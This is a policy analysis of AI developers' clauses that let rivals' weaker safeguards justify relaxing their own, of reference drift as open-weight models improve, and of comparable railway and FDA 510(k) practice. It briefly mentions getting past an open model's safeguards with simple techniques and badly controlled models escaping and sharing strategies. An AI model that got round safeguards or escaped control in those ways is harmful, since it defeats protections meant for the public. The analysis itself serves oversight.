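Google DeepMind's wording was looser. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still let it consider rivals' models in two decisions. When judging whether its safeguards against misuse were good enough, it could take into account that an equally capable public model had weaker ones. It could also accept weaker security against theft of a model's weights if similar public models had weaker security. The framework did not require Google to announce either decision.

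### What changed in 2026

Google kept both provisions almost word for word in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. That was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

The 2026 edition uses a pre-AI baseline for misuse thresholds, comparing a model with a world without generative AI, but a post-AI baseline for safeguards, where Google also considers rivals' models when deciding whether protections are sufficient. So Google could rate a model as dangerous and still accept modest safeguards because a rival's model has weaker ones. It doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misalignment. A rival's weak safeguards would be a poor reason to accept modest ones there, because each additional misaligned model is a danger of its own.

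OpenAI's clause was still in force when the company rated its Astra model in September, but OpenAI was already revising its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the revision came after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that in November the company set out further measures for research, internal use and public release, including training models without an internet connection.

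Anthropic removed its clause in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

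This makes rivals' behaviour more important to the policy than before, even though the clause has gone. In 2025 Anthropic had a fixed standard with an exception for reckless rivals. Now the stricter standard is a recommendation to everyone, and Anthropic's commitment to it depends partly on what others do. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close outside observers of the company think it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, readers could see from the old exception that the commitment was conditional. But Anthropic now describes the old policy as a promise made "without regard to" what other developers did, so it can hardly blame readers who took it that way.

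Anthropic also accepted new duties. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and has promised to acknowledge there when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
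- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a real check, though the policy doesn't define "major".

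Comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic stricter. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with models that could automate AI research can make a strong case for safety, it has promised to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own such models, and to delay development if necessary. It has also promised to hold itself to a high standard if it is clearly ahead. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless and the others are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is not a commitment.

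### Whether anyone has used such a clause

OpenAI appears not to have used its clause, since it would have had to say so publicly and it responded to Astra by adding safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which others race ahead while a careful developer pauses, had not yet arisen. Outsiders can't tell whether Google has relied on a rival's weaker safeguards, because it can consider them as one factor in an internal assessment.

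A company can also let its rivals influence its safeguards by choosing weaker ones from the start, instead of lowering them later. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Sonnet 5's cyber classifiers, whose strictness depended partly on what people could already get elsewhere. That may have been sensible for a model weaker than others on sale, but a rule about announcing reductions would not cover it.

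### The three things a company must establish

Williams and colleagues break the justification into three steps. The company has to show that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. None of the frameworks they studied explained how the company would show these things.

The likely mistakes are to overestimate the rival's model at the first step, for instance by trusting its maker's advertising, and to underestimate its safeguards at the second. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testers who see only a model's answers may miss measures taken before release. Two companies may use different methods that work equally well, so a missing classifier doesn't prove weaker protection. Both mistakes favour lowering safeguards, and so does the commercial pressure on the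 people making the judgement.

Uncertainty also builds up across the steps. If a company is 80% sure of each of the three, and the errors are independent, it can be only 0.8³ ≈ 51% sure of the whole argument.

The first two steps are easier when the rival publishes its weights, since the company can test the model directly, as Anthropic did when it got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. The third step is always hard. OpenAI would have to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in total risk, and Anthropic's 2025 clause relied on the word "small", but neither company gave a number.

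### When blocked attackers don't switch

Two of the conditions for misuse risk to stay the same are that attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. A simple calculation shows how much the risk depends on them.

Suppose 100 attackers start with the company's model. Let *a* be the share who get past its safeguards, and let *s* be the share of the blocked attackers who then move to the rival's model, which refuses nobody. The share who end up with help is

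*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

If the company relaxes its safeguards so that they block 60% of attackers instead of 95%, *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.40:

| Blocked attackers who switch | Attackers helped, 95% blocked | Attackers helped, 60% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 90.5 | 94 |
| 30% | 33.5 | 58 |
| None | 5 | 40 |

Relaxing the safeguards is harmless only if every blocked attacker switches. If 30% switch, relaxing them raises the number who get help by 73%. Nobody publishes good estimates of *s*, and it probably varies a lot. A professional criminal group will know which models are unprotected and have the hardware to run them, while someone acting alone may give up after a refusal. The table also leaves out anything attackers could gain by using both models together.

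Comparison with a rival is an even weaker excuse for harms that no attacker intends, because these grow with the number of users and models. Williams and colleagues suggest that if badly controlled models escaped from several companies, the models might also make each other more dangerous by exchanging code and strategies.

### The race to the bottom

Even companies that make no mistakes could lead each other to lower their safeguards. If each measures itself against its rivals, the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. When one company cuts its safeguards, others follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage. Safeguards can also erode slowly, through many small reductions that each look justified. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards collectively.

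Commercial pressure can also favor strong safeguards, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company with strong safeguards is better prepared for regulation. These advantages may be enough to persuade some companies to keep their safeguards strong. But the benefits take time to appear, while monitoring that adds 20% to computing needs raises costs immediately.

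OpenAI wrote that it would keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom. Suppose three companies block 95%, 90% and 50% of attempts at misuse. Without such a rule, the two careful companies could weaken their safeguards until they block 50% or less, and the third could respond by weakening its own further. If both careful companies follow the rule, they have to keep blocking more than 50%.

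That limits the race, but the careful companies could still drop to 51%, because OpenAI did not specify how much stricter its safeguards had to be. The rule is even weaker when the rival publishes its model's weights. Attackers can then strip out the safeguards, so almost any safeguard on a hosted model is stricter. Nearly the only limit left would be OpenAI's condition that total risk must not meaningfully increase, which is the hardest condition to check.

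Public acknowledgement lets regulators, researchers and the rival dispute the company's reasoning. It also deters companies that would be embarrassed to explain why they lowered their safeguards. But announcing that a rival's dangerous model is badly protected also tells attackers which model to use. In the example above, if the news raised the share of blocked attackers who switch from 30% to 90%, the number who got help would rise from 33.5 to 90.5 before the company had relaxed its own safeguards. It would be safer to give the details to a regulator and publish only the decision.

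### Whether a rival's recklessness is an excuse

Even if a company has correctly calculated that lowering its safeguards would change nothing, critics of marginal risk object that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse its own, as in the analogy with the careless virus laboratories. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where a company would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

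The critics also object that the reasoning discourages cooperation. Each company treats its rivals' behaviour as a fact it can't change, although the obvious solution is for all of them to agree on stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis by reference to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and the dispute is largely about whether those risks are unavoidable. If a treaty or a regulator could reduce them, a company that uses them to justify its own has given up on reducing them too early. This may be why Anthropic has to report its efforts to secure regulation whenever it makes the argument.

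One reply is that a catastrophe may be overdetermined, meaning that it would happen even if any one of the companies stopped. Suppose that each company has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, that the first such AI decides the outcome, and that it has a 10% chance of being safe. The numbers are deliberately extreme:

| Companies | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
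|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third company adds only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total. The reply's arithmetic is correct, and dividing the total by the number of companies does not give a company's marginal risk. But each of the three companies can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points given the other two, and if all three act on that, the chance of catastrophe is 89.3%, compared with zero if all three stopped. The calculation also leaves out that a third competitor may make the others hurry.

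With smaller risks, the result depends on whether the risks are independent. Suppose ten companies each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The tenth company adds 0.99⁹ × 1% ≈ 0.91 percentage points to the total risk, nearly its full 1%, so its rivals' carelessness gives it almost no excuse for its own.

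If the risks are fully correlated, so that either all ten systems fail or none does, the total is 1% and the tenth company adds nothing. That could happen if the danger came from a flaw in a training method that all ten used. Real risks are probably partly correlated, since the companies use similar technology but different data and safeguards. If about half of each company's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 5.4%.

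A company that argues from marginal risk should therefore say how correlated it thinks the risks are, and why. Its own contribution looks smallest if the risks are fully correlated, but then every other company can make the same claim, even though together they run a 1% risk of catastrophe.

Courts have dealt with this problem in other industries. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues see a similar legal risk for AI companies when several models contribute to harming the same person, for example by generating sexual images of them without their consent. A company that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then weakened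 them to match a competitor would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

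## Keeping the comparison valid as models improve

A company can keep all its safeguards, compare each new model honestly, and still release a dangerous one, because the models it compares against get stronger too. This is called reference drift. It can happen when each comparison allows a small increase in capability, because those increases add up. It can also happen when a developer allows no increase, because the best model already available to people keeps improving.

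### Small allowances that add up

Suppose experts think a model becomes a serious concern when it scores 60 points on a test of some dangerous ability. A developer's first model scores 40, and a full assessment finds it safe. The developer then accepts any new model that scores no more than 3 points above the last one it accepted. If each release uses the whole allowance, the next seven models score 43, 46, 49, 52, 55, 58 and 61. Every model passes its comparison, but the last one is above the level of concern.

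If the first model scores *s*, the allowance is *m* and the level of concern is *T*, the number of releases needed to reach *T* is

(*T* − *s*) / *m* = (60 − 40) / 3 ≈ 6.7

A smaller allowance only delays the problem. With 1 point per release, the developer's twentieth release reaches 60. A single model 21 points better than its predecessor would fail, but the same gain split into seven updates would pass.

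The statistical test described earlier slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose the test has a 3-point margin and enough tasks that an equally capable model passes 80% of the time. A model that is truly 3 points better then passes only 5% of the time, but one that is 1 point better passes about half the time. Adding tasks speeds up the drift, because almost any model less than 3 points better would pass a very large test.

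A chain of comparisons also makes the total increase harder to measure. If the developer runs fresh tests each time, the errors accumulate. After seven comparisons, the 95% range for the total increase is about 6 points either way, compared with about 2.4 points for a single comparison between the newest model and the first one.

Several companies can also raise the level together. Thinking Machines, Z.ai, Mistral, Moonshot AI and Amazon all published the weights of large models between mid-July and 1 December 2026. If each had released a model 3 points above the best one then available for download, together they would have raised the level by 15 points, even though each company had used the allowance only once. In practice, some of these models, including those from Thinking Machines and Amazon, were behind the best open model on the day they were published.

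### A limit that rises with the frontier

Now suppose that the allowance is zero, so a new model may be only as capable as the best one people can already download. Let *F*(*t*) be the capability of the best closed model in month *t*, and suppose that the best open-weight model trails it by *L* months. The limit on a new release is then

limit in month *t* = *F*(*t* − *L*)

The rule therefore permits whatever the closed frontier could do *L* months ago. The limit rises as fast as the frontier if *L* stays the same, and faster if *L* shrinks. For example, if *L* falls from 8 months to 5 over a year, the limit advances by 15 months of closed-frontier progress in that year.

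Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capabilities index has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If the dangerous ability in the worked example improved at that rate, and the best downloadable model scored 40 today, the limit would reach 60 in about 17 months.

The best downloadable model sets the limit, which moves only when a developer exceeds it. That developer needs a different argument, such as the benefits that Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.3. Every other developer can then point to the new model and say that their own models add no risk.

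For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, the limit reaches that model's hacking ability in October or November. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, only five points below Mythos Preview.

### How far open-weight models trail

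The limit depends heavily on *L*, and estimates of *L* range from about two months to ten. Three estimates from the second half of 2026 show how much *L* depends on the measure used. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July, and Epoch AI published *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) in October. In December, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used a general index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, he looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

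| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

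The biggest reason for the differences is that open models are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American government test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The gap can vary even within hacking. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on the same exploit-building benchmark.

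AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

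The lag also depends on the date when it is measured. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so the limit rises in jumps. AISI counts from one release to another, while Lee and Barry count back from October. If Lee and Barry counted from 25 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, their lag would be about four to six months, close to AISI's result.

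Open models tend to look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on those with private data and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or that the answers end up in its training data. A private test in the relevant domain is therefore a better guide to the capabilities of models that attackers can download.

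It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for newer ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, shows the average lag on its general index rising from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and Raschka's lags at release have gone up and down since 2024.

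A developer that can choose the lag estimate can choose its own limit. At 14 points a year, using a three-month lag instead of a seven-month one raises the limit by almost 5 points, more than the whole allowance in the worked example. Developers should measure the lag in the domain the claim covers and, if two good measures disagree, use the longer lag.

None of these lags account for price. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI estimated that DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 a task and Anthropic's cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. The open model came out five months later with similar hacking scores, but an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with it for the same money.

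### Warnings of risk creep

Several groups have warned about drift, based on reasoning about how comparisons work rather than measurements of harm. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may appear to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for what happens when several models each add an increase in risk too small to cross a company's threshold, and the increases compound. The Forum represents the companies that a stricter rule would bind, so its admission is worth taking seriously. It suggests, as one approach, that companies keep their safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. This would discourage a company from falling behind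 its rivals on safety. But the baseline also moves, so it would not stop all the companies from loosening their standards together.

Ziosi and colleagues compare the danger to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. They think that mixed baselines and comparisons with rivals make it worse and can create a false sense of safety. They list as an open problem how to define risk so that increases accumulating across the whole industry are still counted, and deliberately propose no solution. They assign the problem to developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations, and classify it as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a gap in scientific knowledge.

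*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends fixed limits on severe outcomes, set through deliberation among many parties before the harm happens. It favors "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for complete data. Fixed limits would directly stop the accepted level of risk from drifting upward from one model to the next, if people can agree on the limits and measure how close a model is to them.

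### Why an old baseline can be wrong too

The danger of a given capability depends on how well people can defend against it. Suppose that in 2026 a model scoring 43 on a capability test lets attackers succeed 1% of the time, and one scoring 55 lets them succeed 4% of the time. Defenders then spend two years fixing their systems, and by 2028 attackers using the model scoring 55 succeed only 1% of the time. A limit kept at 43 would rule out that model, although it is now no more dangerous than the model accepted in 2026 was then. The developer might have to add safeguards that annoy customers and prevent very little harm.

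This is a serious objection to frozen baselines in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones. AISI describes this lag as a window for preparation. The wave of disclosures in October 2026 suggests that defenders are using it. Lambert thinks the work of fixing vulnerabilities across the internet has sped up, though the rise in reported vulnerabilities will take a long time to level off.

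The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies may be unable to maintain a fixed standard without an industry-wide or international one. Some of the safeguards a fixed standard requires may also stop helping once attackers can download an equivalent model.

But better defences don't always reach people in time. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into attacks when the fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. Defences also improve at different speeds. A browser can update itself in days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. Threats can also get worse for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case an old baseline understates the present risk.

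If defences have improved, the developer can raise its limit openly and publish the evidence. Comparing a new model with the latest models raises the limit whether or not defences have improved, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the defences.

### The worked example under stricter rules

The developer freezes the reference by naming one model, assessing it fully on a stated date, and comparing every later release with it. In the worked example, the reference stays at 40 and the limit at 43. The first new release passes with a score of 43, but the second fails with 46, even though it is only 3 points above the first.

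| Rule | First release that fails |
|---|---|
| No more than 3 points above the previous model | None |
| No more than 3 points above the first model | Second, at 46 |
| No more than 3 points above the previous model, and 10 in total | Fourth, at 52 |
| No more than 3 points above the previous model, and below 60 | Seventh, at 61 |

If a model fails the comparison, the developer can still assess it fully and, if the risk is acceptable, make it the new reference. But if the developer does this each time a release fails, the reference still rises, from 40 to 46, then 52, then 58. The seventh release scores 61, which is within 3 points of 58, so it passes. To prevent this, the developer has to shrink the margin as the reference approaches the threshold. When the reference is 58, the margin can be no more than 2 points.

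Comparing every release to a frozen reference model takes a lot of work. In the example, the developer needs three full assessments in seven releases. It also has to keep the old model running and, for each release, test it with the same new tools as the new model. Eventually new models will solve nearly every task in the original test, and the developer will have to rerun the old model on harder tasks.

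Freezing the baseline works only for the inherited-safety form of the argument. A developer claiming that its model adds no risk has to compare it with current models, so the developer needs another limit to stop the baseline from drifting.

### Caps and absolute thresholds

A cap limits the total increase in capability since the last full assessment while letting the developer make small updates with little extra work. It is a reasonable compromise for a company that releases often. However, the developer has to keep scores on one scale for years and justify the size of the cap, which is hard without knowing the capability level at which models become dangerous.

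According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment if a new model was "notably more capable" than earlier ones. A model could meet that definition through a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests relevant to risk. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.

A rule that requires a new full assessment after a fourfold gain stops drift only if the developer measures the gain from the last fully assessed model. Suppose five releases in a row each gain a factor of three. The total gain since the last full assessment reaches nine at the second release, which triggers a new assessment. If the developer instead measures each gain from the previous release, none reaches four, and the total grows to 3⁵ = 243 without a new assessment. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

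A company can use an absolute risk threshold alongside the comparison. In the simplest version that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes, a company whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold must add safety measures until the risk falls below it. A company can also set two thresholds, rejecting any risk above the higher one and accepting risks between the two only with specific measures. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits don't depend on how dangerous other operators' plants are.

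The drawback of an absolute threshold is that the developer has to estimate absolute risk, which comparison was meant to avoid. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this for cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, which are models that link uncertain factors by probabilities. They would combine test results with evidence about how attackers behave, and update the estimate as new evidence arrives. The estimate might still be rough, but it could show that risk is approaching the threshold, which a comparison with the previous model never shows.

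A developer can also use a capability score as a stand-in for risk, as the worked example does. It should then set its limit well below 60 to allow for error in the tests. With a safety margin of 10 points, the fourth release fails instead of the seventh. A capability threshold can also drift if the developer raises it whenever a model gets close, so the developer should change it only because of new evidence about attacks or defences.

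### Re-testing and expiry

Full assessments on a regular schedule catch increases that nobody thought worth investigating at the time. If the developer in the example releases a model every two months and runs a full assessment every six, the third release scores 49 and the sixth scores 58, so another 3-point update would cross the level of concern. The schedule should also cover models that people are already using, because better elicitation can reveal capabilities that earlier tests missed.

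Full assessments cost money and take up staff who could be testing new models, and a fixed schedule can still miss a sudden jump in capability. AISI has tested the cyber ability of leading models since 2023, and two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps it had seen. A developer therefore also needs to define events that trigger an early test, such as a large gain on a benchmark or a new attack technique.

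The argument should also expire if the reference model turns out to be unsafe or is withdrawn, though the effect of withdrawal depends on the form of the argument. A no-added-risk claim fails immediately if people can no longer get the reference model. Anyone who had cited the public availability of Claude Fable 5 would have lost that support on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic suspended the model, and regained it on 1 July. An inherited-safety claim can survive withdrawal because the old comparison may still be correct, but the developer can't rerun that comparison with better tools unless it has kept a working copy of the reference model.

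If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, every argument that goes back to it loses its support. In the worked example, a flaw discovered in the first model would affect all seven later ones, including those the developer never compared with it directly. The developer needs a record of which arguments depend on which model, and a deadline for replacing them. The European Union's Code of Practice allows six months for this.

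If a model's status as a reference can expire, its developer has a reason not to look too hard for faults in it, because finding one could mean reassessing several products at once. An outside body is therefore a better judge of whether the model still qualifies. Expiry also does little about open weights that people have already downloaded, beyond stopping developers from citing that model to justify the next one.

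The inherited-safety claim for the imaginary Model A could include its own expiry terms:

> This argument expires on 1 April 2027. It expires earlier if we can no longer run version 2.0, or if new evidence shows that its risk was not acceptable. Until then we will compare every new version with version 2.0, even if we have released others since.

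## What railways and medical devices show about comparison with earlier products

Railway engineers and medical device makers argued that new products were safe by comparing them with earlier ones long before AI developers did. French and European railway rules accept this argument only if the earlier system has a good record in use. American medical device rules mostly don't require such a record, and researchers have documented the consequences.

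### Railways: a reference that use has proven

French engineers call the principle GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). The current rules for metros and tramways use a near-synonym, GAME, which replaces *aussi bon* with *équivalent*. A 2017 decree requires every new or modified system to be, overall, at least as safe for passengers, staff and bystanders as existing comparable systems. STRMTG, the state agency for this kind of transport, explains how to show that a system meets this requirement in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

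The word "overall" allows some trade-offs, so a designer can make up for a weak component with a better one elsewhere or stricter maintenance. But a lower risk of hitting pedestrians can't offset a higher risk of derailment or fire, which could kill many people at once. The designer also can't count the benefit of travellers switching from roads to the new tram, because the agency thinks this would inevitably lower safety standards. An AI developer makes much the same argument when it credits its model with drawing users away from a less safe one.

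A company can show equivalence by following recognised standards, comparing its system with an existing one, or analysing the risks directly. For a comparison, the reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. A metro must be compared with another metro. The company must list every difference between the two systems and every change in standards since the reference was designed, then fix or justify each one. A new design with no comparable predecessor needs a direct risk analysis. The guide also says that matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough to justify opening a new one.

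By the 3/*T* rule, two years without an accident give an upper bound of 1.5 accidents a year. Near misses make the record more informative because they happen more often. If a tramway had 50 near misses for every serious accident (an invented figure), two years without a near miss would give an upper bound of 1.5/50 = 0.03 serious accidents a year, or about one every 33 years. This works only if staff notice and report near misses, and if the ratio is roughly right.

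The European Union has a similar rule for changes to its railways. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets four conditions for a reference system:

1. Use has already proven that its safety level is acceptable, and it "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country concerned.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
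3. It operates under similar conditions.
4. Its physical environment is similar.

The word "therefore" suggests that approval today follows from the good record and is not a separate test. On that reading, the condition is looser than the French guide, which requires the company to check an old reference against current standards.

If a reference meets all four conditions, the company may treat the risks it covers as acceptable. If the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other methods. If it can't show this, it must add safety measures.

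The regulation also guards against reference drift. Only "significant" changes need the full process, but a company deciding whether a change is significant must take into account all recent safety-related changes it judged insignificant. Seven small updates would therefore count together. The company must also consider how new and complex the change is, and whether the company could monitor and undo it.

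An independent body assesses the company's work, but this body can be part of the same company. The company decides what to do about the body's conclusions, as long as it documents any disagreement.

### Medical devices: equivalence to anything already on sale

Before 1976, American companies could sell medical devices without proving that they were safe or worked. Congress then created two main routes to market, both run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). High-risk devices were supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Most others go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Devices sold before 1976 could serve as predicates, and a 1990 law let companies cite later ones too, so one cleared device could become the basis for clearing the next.

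Comparing a new product with an earlier one can work well when the product is simple. FDA's *Hemodialysis Blood Tubing Sets* (2026) covers the plastic tubes that carry blood to and from a dialysis machine. The maker compares its tubing with an earlier product, the predicate, preferably in a table of uses, materials, design and performance. The FDA recommends testing at least three sets of each model, for example by checking for leaks at 1.5 times the maximum pressure on the label. If the results fall outside the predicate's range, the maker should explain why the difference doesn't matter. Engineers know most of the ways a tube can fail, so the comparison covers most of the risk.

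The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to review the system after 35 years. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), found that nobody had ever systematically assessed the safety of individual devices sold before 1976. Clearance therefore showed only that a new device was as safe as its predicate, which is the anchoring problem again. About 15% of the submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the agency found about 99.5% of those equivalent to their predicates.

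The committee concluded that clearance could not become a real safety evaluation while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended replacing the system with one that also follows devices after they go on sale. It did not think there was a public-health crisis, and it saw the long use of older devices as grounds for some confidence in them. But it considered the available data too poor to support firm conclusions about the safety of cleared devices.

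### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. Two months later the Australian joint registry reported that patients with the device needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and worldwide in 2010.

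*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used the FDA's database and documents from its freedom of information office to trace the chain of comparisons behind the implant through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended with three hip implants from before 1976, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Manufacturers had stopped making all three long before 2008, because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hip implants.

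The implant also combined three features that no earlier device had brought together. Each resembled something in a predicate, so DePuy could compare them one at a time, which the researchers call using a "split predicate". None of those comparisons tested how the features worked together.

The FDA had little power to reject an unsafe predicate. Jeffrey Shuren, its head of devices, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. A device that its maker had recalled voluntarily could still serve as a predicate.

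Comparison is only partly to blame, because Congress had meant high-risk devices such as this one to go through full approval. In 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the change, which was still unfinished in December 2012. The case is therefore strong evidence against using comparison for high-risk implants, but weaker evidence against using it for dialysis tubes.

### What later studies counted

Surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue, has a similar history. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 as far back as the records allowed. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 400 older devices in the network, 97% descended from six meshes sold before 1976.

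Three of the older meshes had been recalled for flaws in design or materials that seriously harmed patients. They made up less than 1% of the network, but 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of them. The recalls came three to five years after the meshes went on sale, so other companies could already have cited them as predicates by then. Descent doesn't prove that a new mesh inherited the flaw, since its maker may have changed the part that failed. A surgeon would have trouble tracing a mesh back to a recalled one, because the FDA's public records list only immediate predicates.

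Small differences can also add up to a different product, which researchers call predicate creep. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the ancestry of the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including categories for surgical gauze and operating tables. A change of category is only a sign that somebody should look closer, but it is easier to check than the technical details of 50 devices.

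The strongest evidence that bad predicates matter comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). The study began with 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. Researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices cleared based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

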